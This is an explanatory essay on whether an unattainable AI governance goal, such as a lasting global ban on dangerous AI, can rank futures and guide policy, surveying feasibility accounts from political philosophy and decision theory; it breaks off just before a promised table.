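# Whether unattainable governance goals can rank futures and guide policy choice

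## The question and the ideas it rests on

People who plan for the long-term future rank the ways it could go, and they often put first an outcome that nobody can now bring about. One example comes from AI governance, the study and practice of the norms, laws and institutions under which people build and use artificial intelligence. Someone may think the best world would be one in which nobody builds dangerous AI, meaning AI that could cause catastrophe through misuse or because people lose control of it. (Proposals define "dangerous" differently.) The same person may accept that no government, company or coalition can secure that world today. Legislators still have to vote on bills, and foundations still have to decide which campaigns to fund. How, if at all, does a judgement about the best world help with those decisions?

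The 2026 dispute over banning, pausing or pacing advanced AI has made the question urgent, but political philosophers have argued over it for half a century, and economists face it whenever a market falls short of textbook conditions. One answer is that unattainable goals contribute nothing to the choice, and people should pick the best option they can get. The opposite answer is that people can't tell a compromise from a retreat unless they have a picture of the best world. Deciding between these answers requires a few definitions.

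### Outcomes, rankings and goals

An *outcome*, or future, is a way the world could turn out, described fully enough for someone to judge it better or worse than another. "A ban on dangerous AI" is not detailed enough to be an outcome, because governments could reach the ban by consent, or a few of them could impose it by war and maintain it through constant surveillance. A person could reasonably rank the first of these outcomes near the top of a list and the second near the bottom.

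An *evaluative ranking* orders outcomes from best to worst, and the *ideal* is the outcome ranked first. What an actor should do depends not only on the ranking but also on the *feasible set*: the outcomes that a given actor or group can bring about from where it stands. Feasible sets differ between actors. For example, ten governments acting together can do things that none of them can do alone. Philosophers disagree about what "can" means here, but roughly, an *unattainable outcome* is outside the feasible set of every present actor, although logic and the laws of nature allow it.

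A *governance goal* is an outcome that an actor adopts as the aim of its policies. An actor need not adopt the outcome it ranks highest, because ranking outcomes is a judgement and adopting a goal is a decision. A government may rank a global prohibition first but adopt a more modest goal.

These definitions rest on a principle called the *separation of value and feasibility*, which says that how good an outcome is does not depend on whether anyone can bring it about. A cure that no doctor has yet found would still be better than the treatment patients now get. Likewise, if treaty talks collapse, a government has reason to change its plans, but on this principle it has no reason to think less of the world the treaty would have produced.

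### Five futures and two evaluators

The small example below makes the definitions easier to use. It shows illustrative values, not estimates, for two evaluators side by side.

| Outcome | What happens | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global prohibition that holds | Nobody anywhere builds dangerous AI, and the rule lasts | 100 | 60 |
| Coordinated slowdown | The leading countries and developers agree to go more slowly, and do | 85 | 85 |
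| Race with safeguards | Rivals compete, but under testing, monitoring and security rules | 50 | 50 |
| Partial pause | A halt binds only some countries, developers or kinds of work | 30 | 30 |
| Unchecked race | Rivals compete without effective safeguards | 10 | 10 |

The partial pause scores low because both evaluators assume that the careful developers stop while the rest carry on. Someone who expected the reckless ones to stop instead would score it higher.

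An *ordinal* ranking gives only the order, from first to fifth. In a *cardinal* ranking, like the ones in the table, the sizes of the gaps also matter. For the first evaluator, the step from an unchecked race to a partial pause (20 points) is worth more than the step from a coordinated slowdown to a prohibition (15 points). The zero and the unit of a cardinal scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

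When a policy is a gamble, the order of the outcomes may not settle the choice, and the gaps between their values start to matter. Suppose one policy is certain to lead to a race with safeguards, worth 50, and another has an even chance of leading to a coordinated slowdown, worth 85, or an unchecked race, worth 10. An evaluator who goes by expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, puts the gamble at (85 + 10) / 2 = 47.5 and turns it down. If the slowdown is worth 95 instead, the order of the five outcomes stays the same, but the gamble is worth 52.5 and the evaluator takes it.

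The second evaluator gives the prohibition only 60 because people would forgo benefits under it, and these could be large. *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford (Dafoe 2018), counted advances in medicine, energy, education, science and economic growth among the opportunities, alongside risks ranging from entrenched totalitarianism to human extinction. An evaluator who thinks a lasting prohibition would deprive humanity of much of this progress has a reason to prefer a slowdown, which then becomes that evaluator's ideal.

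Both evaluators can be sure that the prohibition is unattainable and still differ by 40 points on how good it would be. Because they agree on the other four outcomes, they will choose the same policy as long as no policy has any chance of producing the prohibition. If a policy has a 1% chance of producing it, their estimates of that policy differ by 0.4 points, which will seldom change a decision. The prohibition can make a larger difference to policy only if it influences choices in some way other than as a possible outcome.

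### Three jobs for an unattainable outcome

The prohibition could serve as a *benchmark* against which people compare the outcomes they can attain. An evaluator unsure how to rank a slowdown against a race with safeguards might ask how far each falls short of a world without dangerous AI, and in what respects. A government could instead treat the prohibition as a *target* that present policy should approach over the long run. It would then favour measures that bring the prohibition nearer, perhaps even if they make the next few years somewhat worse. Or the prohibition might work as a *public demand* that changes what other people do. A movement may call for a prohibition without expecting to get one, hoping that legislators will settle for a slowdown they would otherwise have refused.

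An ideal may do one of these jobs and fail at another. The Carnot limit, the highest efficiency that physics allows a heat engine working between two temperatures, is a good benchmark for real engines. But nobody would want an engine that reached it, because the engine would have to run infinitely slowly and so would deliver no power.

Something similar could hold for AI. A partial pause looks like a small prohibition, since some developers stop, but the first evaluator scores it 20 points below a race with safeguards. That evaluator could keep prohibition as a benchmark and still reject a partial pause, the most obvious route to it. A public demand depends even less on identifying the best outcome, because it can succeed even if what people demand is not the best outcome. Suppose that the second evaluator is right and a slowdown beats a prohibition. A campaign for a prohibition that ended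 in a slowdown would then have achieved something better than it demanded. Publicly demanding a sound target can also backfire if it drives away the governments whose help is needed to reach it.

### Where the ideas come from

The modern source of both the benchmark and the target is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971), which divides the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory asks what a perfectly just society would be like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* entry, it makes the simplifying assumptions that people are generally willing to comply with the chosen principles and that social conditions are favourable enough for them to do so, with no famine or collapsing state. Nonideal theory asks how to deal with injustice, including questions of punishment, just war, compensation and civil disobedience. Rawls granted that these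 are the urgent matters, but he put ideal theory first because he believed it to be "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems".

Rawls gave the ideal two uses. People judge existing institutions by it, holding them unjust to the extent that they depart from it without sufficient reason, and it sets "an aim to guide the course of social reform". He admitted that the first use was rough, since he relied largely on intuition to measure departures. One of his examples illustrates the difficulty. City-states that have always killed their prisoners of war agree by treaty to enslave them instead. Rawls thought the change defensible as an advance, provided that the captors did not treat the slaves too severely, and he expected an exchange of prisoners to replace it in time. It is unclear how much a picture of perfect justice adds to that verdict. Wiens (2014), in *Against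 Ideal Guidance*, argued that political ideals are uninformative about which principles people should try to satisfy in unjust circumstances. In a later reply to critics, Wiens accepted that their objections were largely correct and rebuilt his case on narrower grounds.

Rawls's ideal is out of reach for now, but he worked within what he called the fixed constraints of human life and assumed that a just society "can in due course be achieved". A global prohibition also differs from his ideal in a way that matters for policy, because a world in which nobody ever builds dangerous AI may never be achievable.

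The call to think about ideals for AI in particular came from the 2018 agenda, which divided research on AI governance into three clusters. Dafoe explained the clusters by analogy with building a new city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel, and research on AI politics is like studying what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might harm one another. "AI ideal governance" is like drawing up master plans for the best city. Its guiding question is "if we could sufficiently cooperate, what might we cooperate to build?"

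Dafoe gave two reasons for asking it: to steer events in desirable directions, and to help rivals cooperate by offering them an appealing, shared vision. The first is the target role. The second is close to the public demand, although Dafoe had in mind an invitation more than a threat. He hoped that a sufficiently attractive model of governance could serve as a "beacon" to lead rivals out of a race, after which the problem would be sequencing the steps needed to reach it. In slides from the following year, Dafoe (2019) listed policy as a separate field that translates long-term goals into near-term action. In the agenda, however, he wanted the ideal to be not only good but also politically stable and acceptable to powerful governments and firms given their incentives, so much of the judgment about feasibility is made before the ranking starts.

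Dafoe called this cluster the least developed of the three. Rory Gillis later defended it against the objections that it is dangerous, demotivating and useless for action. Critics who call it dangerous fear that it would force one way of life on everybody, or let a glorious end excuse bad means. Gillis answered that ideal institutions can leave people's private lives alone, and that people can revise an ideal instead of treating it as a fixed plan. This meets the charge that ideals are dangerous by nature, which is the only version he set out to answer. He put aside the historical question of whether particular ideals have done harm in practice.

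Gillis makes a weaker case that ideals motivate people. A distant ideal may leave people lamenting how far away it is, and fear of catastrophe may move more of them than hope does. He replied that different people respond to different things, but conceded that ideals the public finds weird may well be ineffective. In *Possible directions in AI ideal governance research*, a follow-up list of research questions, he advised anyone designing an ideal to ask whether it is meant to motivate people or to guide action. That advice fits the prohibition well, since a campaigner and a civil servant would want quite different things from a prohibition.

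The charge of uselessness applies most directly to unattainable outcomes. In Gillis's example, people who want AI to take over only the dull jobs have reason to develop systems that work alongside humans, while people who want it to take over all jobs have reason to favour a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. So the choice of ideal affects policy now. Gillis thought that even if automating all work proved impossible, people would have learned something from finding a life without work attractive, because they could look for ways to share leisure more evenly. This uses the ideal as a benchmark, and it depends on the attractive feature being available in smaller amounts, as leisure is. Safety from dangerous AI may not be, because if three developers out of four stop and the fourth carries on, the world may get much less than three-quarters of the protection.

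## What it means for an outcome to be unattainable

Whether a global prohibition is unattainable depends on what "can" means in the claim that nobody can bring it about. Philosophers have proposed several exact definitions, which lead to different conclusions about cases like this one.

Suppose ten developers are able to build dangerous AI, and consider the outcome in which all of them abstain. This outcome is logically and physically possible, and each developer's part in it consists mainly of not doing something. The obstacle is that ten separate organisations must all abstain, and some of them don't want to.

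### Success conditional on trying

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, define an outcome as feasible for an agent if the agent has a reasonable probability of success, conditional on trying. They don't say how high that probability must be. They reject two simpler definitions, possibility and likelihood. It is logically and physically possible for a person with no medical training to perform a successful brain operation, but nobody would call it feasible. A father who is too lazy to get out of bed on Saturday will almost certainly miss his daughter's hockey game, but going is feasible because he could easily get there if he tried. The untrained surgeon would almost certainly fail even if he tried.

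By this test, the feasibility of universal abstention depends on who tries. If all ten developers tried, they would probably succeed. The main doubt is whether they could recognise dangerous AI before they had built it. If they couldn't, they would be more like the surgeon than the father. If only one developer tries, the result depends on the other nine. If each of the nine independently has a 90% chance of abstaining, the chance that they all abstain is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. At 50% each, it falls to about 0.2%.

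Brennan and Southwood count governments, companies and clubs as agents, but they warn that people often say "we ought to" when they mean someone else, or only a part of the group that could not do the thing by itself. The agent who ought to act has to be the same agent for whom the action is feasible. Humanity may be able to stop building dangerous AI if it tries, but that doesn't show what a single government can do.

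### A yes-or-no test and a matter of degree

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, kept the idea of conditional probability and split feasibility in two. An outcome is feasible in the *binary* sense if at least one agent has an action that gives it any chance at all:

BF(O) if and only if there is an action A such that P(O | A) > 0.

*Scalar* feasibility measures how good that chance is, given the action that would do most to produce the outcome:

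SF(O) = P(O | best action).

She deliberately made the binary test weak, because a strict one would lead people to dismiss very good outcomes too early. Only *hard constraints* can make an outcome infeasible in the binary sense. These include the laws of logic and nature, as well as limits that hold for a time or for a particular agent, such as the most money a builder could beg, steal or borrow. Wiens, who offers a rival account, described them as if they included only the laws of logic and nature. *Soft constraints*, which are economic, institutional and cultural, make an outcome less likely without ruling it out.

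Universal abstention easily passes the binary test, because somebody could call a treaty conference and it might work. The scalar measure is more informative. Suppose a government controls the supply of advanced chips and can use that control to raise each developer's chance of abstaining from 90% to 99%. The chance that all ten developers abstain then rises from about 35% to about 90%.

Lawford-Smith would not count the ten developers as an agent unless they had some procedure for making decisions together. A fruit-pickers' union can pick a vineyard before the grapes go bad, but one willing picker among many unwilling ones can't, and a crowd of pickers with no such procedure isn't an agent. She is similarly reluctant to call global carbon neutrality feasible just because every country could take steps that would achieve it if the others did too, since that would ignore the difficulty of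 collective action. Her reluctance is hard to reconcile with her binary formula, which requires only a chance above zero. It fits the scalar measure better, since no single country can do much to make the rest follow.

She also denies that effort affects feasibility. A man who could stage his wife's favourite opera only by using up all his time and money can still stage it. Doubling one's money by betting on black at a casino takes no effort, but the chance of success is slightly less than half. So a developer that would go bankrupt by abstaining can still abstain.

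### A frontier drawn by all resources together

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, adapted the economic idea of a production possibility frontier, the limit of what an economy can produce with its labour, capital and materials. Wiens extended the list of inputs to technology, institutions, political will and anything else people use to change society. People can convert some of these resources into others, and they can invest them, as when a government uses political will now to build institutions that will make cooperation easier later. An outcome is feasible only if people could produce it with a stock of resources that they have or could acquire. In terms of possible worlds, the outcome must occur on at least one future path from the actual world.

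This account adds to the earlier ones the condition that the requirements be met jointly. In Wiens's illustration, a reform needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. People might be able to supply any one of these but not all four, because what they use for one they can't use for another. Universal abstention might need inspectors, equipment that detects hidden computing, and enough goodwill among rivals to let the inspectors in. A government that used up its goodwill getting access for inspectors might have none left to persuade the last few developers to abstain.

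Wiens offers this only as a necessary condition for feasibility. An outcome that fails it is infeasible, but meeting it doesn't prove that the outcome is feasible.

### When unwillingness counts as inability

The accounts differ most over motivation. Lawford-Smith ignores an agent's own reluctance, because she doesn't want to let agents "off the moral hook" merely for refusing, but she counts other agents' reluctance as a soft constraint. For example, it is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because he would have to act first. Similarly, a developer that refuses to stop can't cite its own refusal as a reason why abstention is infeasible, though the other nine developers can cite it.

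Wiens replied that this assumes the concept is meant to settle what people owe, which is an open question. He counted motivation as a resource like any other and pointed out that a lack of it need not be anyone's fault. When the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that the others will cooperate, even well-meaning agents may be too afraid to go first. He thought the breakdown of economic cooperation between the two world wars was probably such a case. Ten developers who all want to stop but don't trust one another would be in the same position. But he placed an option outside the frontier only if people find themselves incapable of choosing it, so a refusal alone doesn't make an option unattainable.

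Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, reached a similar view by keeping the conditional definition but adding that the agent must be able to try. For example, Pedro could easily brush a spider away from his helpless friend if he decided to, but his phobia may prevent him from deciding. Gilabert therefore looked at three stages: forming the decision, carrying out the action, and getting the intended result. Workers who want a raise might bargain well during a strike but never manage to start one.

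To tell whether an agent is unable or just unwilling to do something, the philosopher Zofia Stemplowska has proposed asking whether some incentive would get the agent to try, even if nobody can offer it. On that test, a company that would stop work for a trillion dollars is unwilling. Agents who act on principle are harder to classify. Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, raised the case of a person who thinks lying is always wrong and wouldn't lie even to save a life. Stemplowska answers by asking what that person would do without the moral belief, but Southwood thought it arbitrary to set aside beliefs and not, say, emotions. The same problem could arise with a developer who sincerely believes that building advanced AI is a duty. A person with a phobia is in any case a poor model for a company, because a company can replace its managers.

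The table applies the three main accounts to a case in which ten developers could all stop, but they have no shared decision-making body and some will probably refuse.

| Account | Test | Result for universal abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan and Southwood | Would the agent probably succeed if it tried? | Feasible for all ten together, if they count as one agent; infeasible for one developer alone |
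| Lawford-Smith, binary | Does any agent have an action with some chance of producing it? | Feasible |
| Lawford-Smith, scalar | How likely is it, given the best action? | Not very feasible, unless someone has strong leverage over all ten |
| Wiens | Does any path lead there from present resources, including motivation? | Infeasible if nothing could get the reluctant developers to stop; otherwise undecided |

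It can be worth trying to achieve an outcome even when it is judged infeasible. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck. The chance is one in 52, so it would be odd to say that you are obliged to draw the jack, but you should still pick a card. He concludes that people should generally work with degrees of feasibility rather than a fixed threshold, which would hide differences between options on the same side of it.

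### Feasible by when?

All of these tests must specify a time. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese now, but she can enrol in a class and become able to speak it later. Gilabert built a "dynamic approach" on this point. Soft constraints change over time, and people can change them deliberately, so acting now can make more outcomes feasible later. He argues that people who can't yet do what justice requires may have "dynamic duties" to increase their power to do it. For example, a party leader who expects power to corrupt her might step down and then work to change the party's rules to discourage corruption.

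Governments that cannot inspect one another's data centres today could spend five years training inspectors and testing equipment. They might then be able to enforce an agreement they can't enforce now. If they spent those years on something else, the agreement would still be unattainable.

Wiens objected that talk of making the infeasible feasible makes no sense on his definition. If a series of steps leads from here to an outcome, the outcome is already feasible, however long the series. This dispute is largely about terminology. Both sides can accept that universal abstention is out of reach this year and that decisions made this year affect whether it will be within reach in ten years. But the choice of definition affects which outcomes people call unattainable. For Wiens, only outcomes that no series of steps leads to are unattainable, and they will stay that way whatever anyone does.

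It is very hard to know which of these describes universal abstention. As part of his case against using ideals as targets, Wiens doubted that anyone can locate the frontier with confidence beyond the medium term, because changes in money, technology, institutions and motives interact and compound. Claiming that abstention will *never* be feasible therefore requires much more evidence than claiming that it is infeasible this decade.

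### Reaching an outcome and keeping it

All ten developers might happen to abstain for a day without anyone planning it, but they probably wouldn't do so for fifty years. Gilabert distinguishes *accessibility*, whether people can reach an arrangement from where they are, from *stability*, whether the arrangement is likely to last once they do. Lawford-Smith includes both in feasibility. On her account, an action is a means to an outcome only if it would produce the outcome in a more or less stable way.

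Wiens thought it was a mistake to include stability in the definition of feasibility. He argued that it is feasible to balance a spinning top on its point, even though a nudge will knock it over. People may want an outcome to be stable, and they usually leave that wish unstated.

Whether stability counts towards feasibility or desirability matters little as long as people say how long the outcome is supposed to last. Lawford-Smith allowed that it could count towards desirability, and suggested that people who ask about feasibility usually have some length of time in mind. One year of abstention and fifty years of abstention are then different outcomes. If abstention had a 95% chance of surviving each year, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting twenty years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty. The global prohibition described earlier includes the condition that the rule lasts, so showing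 that governments could sign such a treaty wouldn't show that they could achieve the prohibition.

### What people use the word for

By the time he wrote *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood had come to doubt that definitions like these could be tested against ordinary speech, because people use "feasible" too loosely. He asked instead what people use claims about feasibility to do, and answered that they use them to mark which actions are worth deliberating about. He compared this to legal jurisdiction. Australia can pass a wise or a foolish law about moped licences in Australia, but it can't make valid law about skateboard helmets in New Zealand. Likewise, if an option is feasible, there is a decision to make about it, but its feasibility is no reason to choose it.

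An option falls outside this jurisdiction if an insurmountable obstacle stops people from deciding on it or carrying it out, or stops their decision from determining the result. Low probability alone isn't enough. Southwood is almost certain never to read the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, but he could deliberate about whether to. A fluke, such as hitting a bullseye a hundred times in a row while blindfolded, does fall outside, because it is possible but no decision could ensure it. Southwood counts this against accounts based on possibility, including Wiens's, since a fluke can be consistent with all the resources people have. Wiens can reply that he offered only a necessary condition.

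On Southwood's view, a joint action is infeasible if the parties disagree intractably or have no way of making a decision together. So universal abstention is infeasible for ten developers with no common forum, even though it would be easy if they all tried. But it may be feasible for some of them to set up a forum, which would change their circumstances. Southwood also warns that when people wrongly judge something infeasible, they stop deliberating about it and so are unlikely to discover the mistake.

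In *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (*Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, 2025), Carey accepts that people use the word in this way, but argues that they also use it to allocate blame, to predict what will succeed, and to compare a proposal with similar ones that have worked elsewhere. Carey imagines activists who want to abolish capital punishment and have good reason to think that voters will respond to arguments about cost but not to arguments about human dignity. The voters could vote for abolition out of respect for dignity, and the activists may blame them for not doing so. But the activists can't make them do it, and would be irresponsible to plan as if they could. The same vote can therefore be feasible for the voters and infeasible for the activists to bring about, without contradiction.

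Southwood had already argued against giving feasibility a role in blame. He observed that people often blame others for failing to do something infeasible, for instance when those others deliberately made it infeasible. Carey answered that they deserve blame only because they could have acted differently at some earlier time. This seems right. A developer that has let the public download a dangerous model can't call back the copies, but it could have kept the model private. Carey's wider account is also more useful for following a policy debate, because each use of the word "feasible" requires different facts, though his answer doesn't show that blame is as central to the concept of feasibility as deliberation is.

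### What "a ban is infeasible" can mean

An official who says that a ban on dangerous AI is infeasible could be making several different claims. A rival government's refusal to sign a treaty might seem to support most of them, but each needs its own evidence:

- *Nobody could carry it out, even if everyone tried.* This is a technical claim. It depends on whether developers and inspectors can tell in advance which systems will be dangerous.
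- *We can't bring it about.* The speaker has to say who "we" are. The evidence would concern that actor's legal powers and its leverage over developers abroad, and it might not carry over to a larger coalition.
- *The others will refuse.* This is a forecast, and past votes, negotiating positions and domestic politics all bear on it. It gives campaigners a reason to adjust their plans but gives those who refuse no excuse.
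- *The others can't bring themselves to agree.* This is a stronger claim than the forecast. Evidence for it would show that they would still refuse if they were offered large incentives, or if they could verify that their rivals had stopped. If verification would change their minds, the obstacle is distrust, and inspections might remove it.
- *It can't happen in time.* This depends on how long it would take to negotiate a ban and build the means of enforcing it, compared with how soon someone could build dangerous AI.
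- *It wouldn't last.* Relevant facts include whether the number of capable developers is growing, whether the cost of building dangerous AI is falling, and how long similar agreements have held.
- *Nothing like it has ever worked.* Here the evidence is historical, and much of the argument will be about which past cases are similar enough to count.

The official might also mean that a ban's drawbacks would be too great. Some philosophers define feasibility as what people can achieve without unacceptable drawbacks. Southwood rejects this definition. If building a communist utopia would require massive violations of human rights, people may have good reason not to consider it, but that doesn't make it impossible for them to build. Wiens also keeps moral judgements out of feasibility, but accepts that the same fact can bear on both feasibility and desirability. If a society could become more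 equal only by authoritarian means, greater equality might be feasible yet less desirable. Likewise, evidence about how intrusively a ban would have to be enforced bears on the ban's value, not on whether anyone can achieve it.

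## Whether the value of a future can be judged apart from its feasibility

Sorting the evidence in this way assumes that people can judge how good a ban would be before they know whether anyone can achieve it. The separation of value and feasibility needs an argument, and a simple one has three premises:

1. How good an outcome is depends only on what the world would be like if the outcome came about.
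2. Whether anyone can now bring the outcome about is not part of what the world would then be like.
3. The descriptions that people rank are full enough to fix everything that matters to an outcome's value.

If all of these premises are true, a change in feasibility alone is never a reason to move a future up or down the ranking. Most of the arguments for separation support premise 1. Premise 3 is the hardest to defend, because people tend to rank futures under short names such as "no dangerous AI".

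### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and walks away saying they are sour, though he has learned nothing about their taste. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (2016; first edition 1983), called this *adaptive preference formation*, in which people adjust what they want to what they can get. He saw it as a problem for the form of utilitarianism that judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would never have them, so it is hard to use his preferences to justify keeping him away.

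Planners can reason in the same circular way. Suppose an official values a global prohibition less after treaty talks collapse, and later opposes new talks, arguing that a prohibition wouldn't be worth much anyway. The official values the prohibition less because they gave up on it, so that lower value can't justify giving up.

Not every change of mind after a failure is like this. Unlike the fox, a Stoic knowingly trains himself to want only what he can have. An official who learned during the talks that inspectors would need access to every private computer has learned something about the prohibition itself. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that the obstacle disappears and nothing else changes. If the prohibition would immediately look better, its infeasibility was lowering its value.

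The fox's choice is consistent, since it makes sense to leave sour grapes alone. Faulting him takes Elster's broad theory of rationality, which requires a person's beliefs and preferences to be rational themselves. What Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, called the thin theory is not enough, because it works only with the person's preferences and feasible set.

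### Counting feasibility twice

Decision theorists treat the separation of desirability from feasibility as a basic rule. Gilboa's *Rational Choice* covers the two concepts before any other topic. In *Rational, Irrational*, Ariel Rubinstein describes the rational person of economics as someone who asks what is desirable and what is possible, then picks the best of what is possible. Vartiainen's (2014) lecture slides, *Advanced Microeconomic Theory*, state that "desirability does not depend on feasibility".

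Judging a future's value separately from its feasibility keeps an evaluator from counting a low probability twice when calculating expected value. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of producing a prohibition worth 100 points. The prohibition then adds 1 point to the policy's expected value. If the evaluator first lowers the prohibition's value to 20 because it is so unlikely, and then multiplies by 1%, the prohibition adds only 0.2 points.

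People can also break the rule in other directions. Vartiainen uses Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him to show how something can become less attractive because it is attainable. A negotiator might likewise undervalue a coordinated slowdown simply because it is on offer. Another set of Vartiainen's slides, *Decision Theory*, gives a mock rule of logic for wishful thinking, "If P implies Q, and Q is fun, then P is true". Someone who longs for a prohibition may come to believe that governments are about to agree to one.

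The rule holds whether feasibility is yes-or-no, as in a textbook passage quoted in *Decision Theory 101* (2010), or a matter of degree, which Cowen (2004) thought more plausible. Cowen considered judging policies by a weighted combination of desirability and feasibility, but weighting them requires measuring each one separately first.

People often fail to judge an outcome's value separately from its likelihood. Fioretti (2009), in *Either, Or. Exploration of an Emerging Decision Theory*, drew on experiments in which people's preference between two bets reverses depending on whether they are asked to choose one or to price both. For example, someone may prefer to play a ticket with a 90% chance of $10 over one with a 10% chance of $90, but demand a higher price to sell the second. The usual explanation is that people think about the chance of winning when they choose and about the prize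 when they sell. Fioretti concluded that people don't judge value and likelihood independently, and that they may have good reasons not to. He quoted the mathematician Glenn Shafer's remark that "goals are more attractive when they are feasible". Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, raised a related concern about decision theory as a whole. He argued that people construct their preferences and probabilities while analysing a decision, so there may be no existing ranking for feasibility to distort.

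Shafer's remark about goals is true, since the chance of success is an excellent reason to adopt one goal over another. But it doesn't count against the principle, which is about the value of outcomes.

The experiments show that people find it hard to judge value separately from likelihood, but they leave open whether people should. *Questions in Decision Theory* (Gilboa, 2010) offers a test in which behaviour is rational for a person if she would not want to change it after someone had analysed it for her without giving her any new facts. The fox would probably fail, because he might well be embarrassed to be told that he calls the grapes sour only because he missed them. Most planners who had rated a prohibition lower only because talks failed would very likely want to correct themselves too. But Gilboa makes the decision maker the final judge, so a planner who heard the analysis and kept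 her rating would not be irrational by this test.

### Facts, principles and forecasts

G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher, gave a more general argument for keeping basic values apart from facts, which he set out at length in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). Suppose someone thinks people should keep their promises because others can pursue their projects only if promises are kept. That fact supports the principle only if something explains why it matters, such as a further principle that people should help one another to pursue their projects. If the further principle also depends on facts, it needs an explanation too. Cohen held that this chain must end, because a person who understands what she believes and why will run out of further principles, and that the last principle doesn't depend on any facts.

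The same goes for facts about feasibility. If the fact that nobody can enforce a prohibition counts against it, some principle has to explain why, such as the principle that governments shouldn't spend effort on projects that can't succeed. That principle is sensible, but it concerns what governments should do and gives no reason to think the world would be worse with the prohibition in place.

Cohen's argument applies only to principles, and a global prohibition isn't a principle. How good the prohibition would be depends on many facts, including how much medical progress people would forgo. The argument supports the claim that people's most basic standards for judging worlds don't vary with what anyone can do. Some critics deny even that, because they think certain facts must hold for a principle to apply at all. A rule for sharing scarce food, for example, has no use where food is unlimited.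 Cohen's defenders can reply that the conditional principle, "share food if it is scarce", holds everywhere.

Estlund (2014), in *Utopophobia*, defended a narrower claim about probability. Critics often object to a demanding theory of justice by pointing out that people will never behave as it requires. Estlund replied, "I never said they would". The theory sets a standard for behavior rather than predicting it, so a prediction that people will fall short can't refute it. Hardly anyone lives up to the rule against lying, even with generous exceptions, but nobody proposes to withdraw the rule for that reason. Estlund found it puzzling that people treat political principles differently.

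Like Brennan and Southwood, he distinguishes what people are unlikely to do from what they are unable to do. For example, he will almost certainly not dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, but he could easily do it.

Estlund grants, for the sake of argument, that justice can't require what people can't do. The separation principle goes further, covering outcomes that no present actor can bring about. But a ranking requires nothing of anyone, and Estlund notes that "Society would be better like this" can be true even if there is nothing sensible to do about it. He also finds some plausibility in Cohen's view that people can be owed justice even when nobody can provide it.

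Estlund suspects that many people assume a standard of justice must also be a suitable practical goal. Likelihood is a fair test of a goal, so they treat it as a test of justice too. He argues instead that if likelihood is not a test of justice, a correct standard need not be a suitable goal. He accepts that acting on such a standard may do harm. He also accepts that the truth about justice might have no more practical use than much of higher mathematics, though he doubts it.

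### Do political values have any content outside practice?

Realists in political theory are the main opponents of this way of thinking. Estlund quotes one, William Galston, who complained about theories that describe an ideal nobody could achieve "under even the most favorable circumstances" and thought yearning for a world beyond politics was at best a diversion. His objection is mainly to spending time on such ideals, and a realist could share it and still agree that the ideal world would be better.

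Other realists challenge premise 1 directly. They hold that words such as "legitimate", "free" and "fair" get their meaning from the institutions people have lived under. Bernard Williams, for example, argued that whether a state is legitimate depends on whether its authority makes sense to the people under it, given their history, so it is a mistake to hold a medieval kingdom to modern liberal standards. On a strong version of this view, it is unclear what someone is praising when they praise a world in which every government freely consents to a permanent ban on dangerous AI. People know what consent to an arms treaty looks like, because governments sign such treaties and sometimes withdraw from them, but they have no experience of consent that permanently binds everyone, including people not yet born.

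This is a reason to be modest about the details. An evaluator who gives that world 100 points and not 90 is claiming a precision that nobody has. But people can learn a concept from practice and then apply it to something they have never seen. Opponents of slavery learned what freedom was from the lives of free people, and could judge that a world with no slaves would be better, even though no such world had existed for thousands of years. The realist argument also does not depend on feasibility. If the problem is that nobody understands what permanent consent would involve, that problem would remain even if permanent consent became easy to obtain.

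### When the menu matters

Premise 2 runs into difficulty because the value of choosing something can depend on what else a person could have chosen. Economists usually assume that it doesn't. In Vartiainen's version of the assumption, if a person chooses *x* from a set of options *A*, and someone then removes some of the other options, leaving a smaller set *B* that still contains *x*, the person will choose *x* from *B* as well:

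If B ⊆ A and c(A) ∈ B, then c(B) = c(A).

Vartiainen shows that, if there are enough choices to observe, this is equivalent to the person having a complete and consistent ranking of the options.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, described how reasonable people can violate the principle that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change a choice. A dinner guest takes an apple when the fruit bowl holds two, but takes nothing when it holds only one, because taking the last apple would be rude. Removing an apple she wasn't going to eat has reversed her choice between an apple and nothing. Her choices are still reasonable, because taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two.

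Sen made a similar point about fasting and starving. Both involve going without food, but only a person who could eat can fast. A world can likewise lack dangerous AI by choice or by inability. People who know how to build it and decide together not to are exercising restraint, which many evaluators would admire, while people stopped by a shortage of chips are merely lucky. The value of the outcome therefore depends partly on what people in that world are able to do.

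Sen's cases don't contradict the separation principle. They show that an outcome's value can depend on which options are open to the people in it, while the principle concerns whether actors today can bring the outcome about. People in a world of voluntary restraint have the option of building dangerous AI, whether or not anyone can now get to that world. Sen himself responded to such cases by distinguishing the bare result of a choice from what he called a comprehensive outcome, which includes how people chose and from what options. With this richer description, the dinner guest has a stable ranking, in which taking an apple when others remain is better than taking nothing, and taking nothing is better than taking the last apple.

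### The means hidden in a description

Premise 3 fails for most of the futures people discuss. The world could reach "no dangerous AI" through voluntary restraint, worldwide surveillance, or an economic collapse that leaves nobody able to build dangerous AI, just as governments could reach a ban by consent or by war. The table gives each route an illustrative value and two forecasts of how likely it is, given that the world ends up without dangerous AI.

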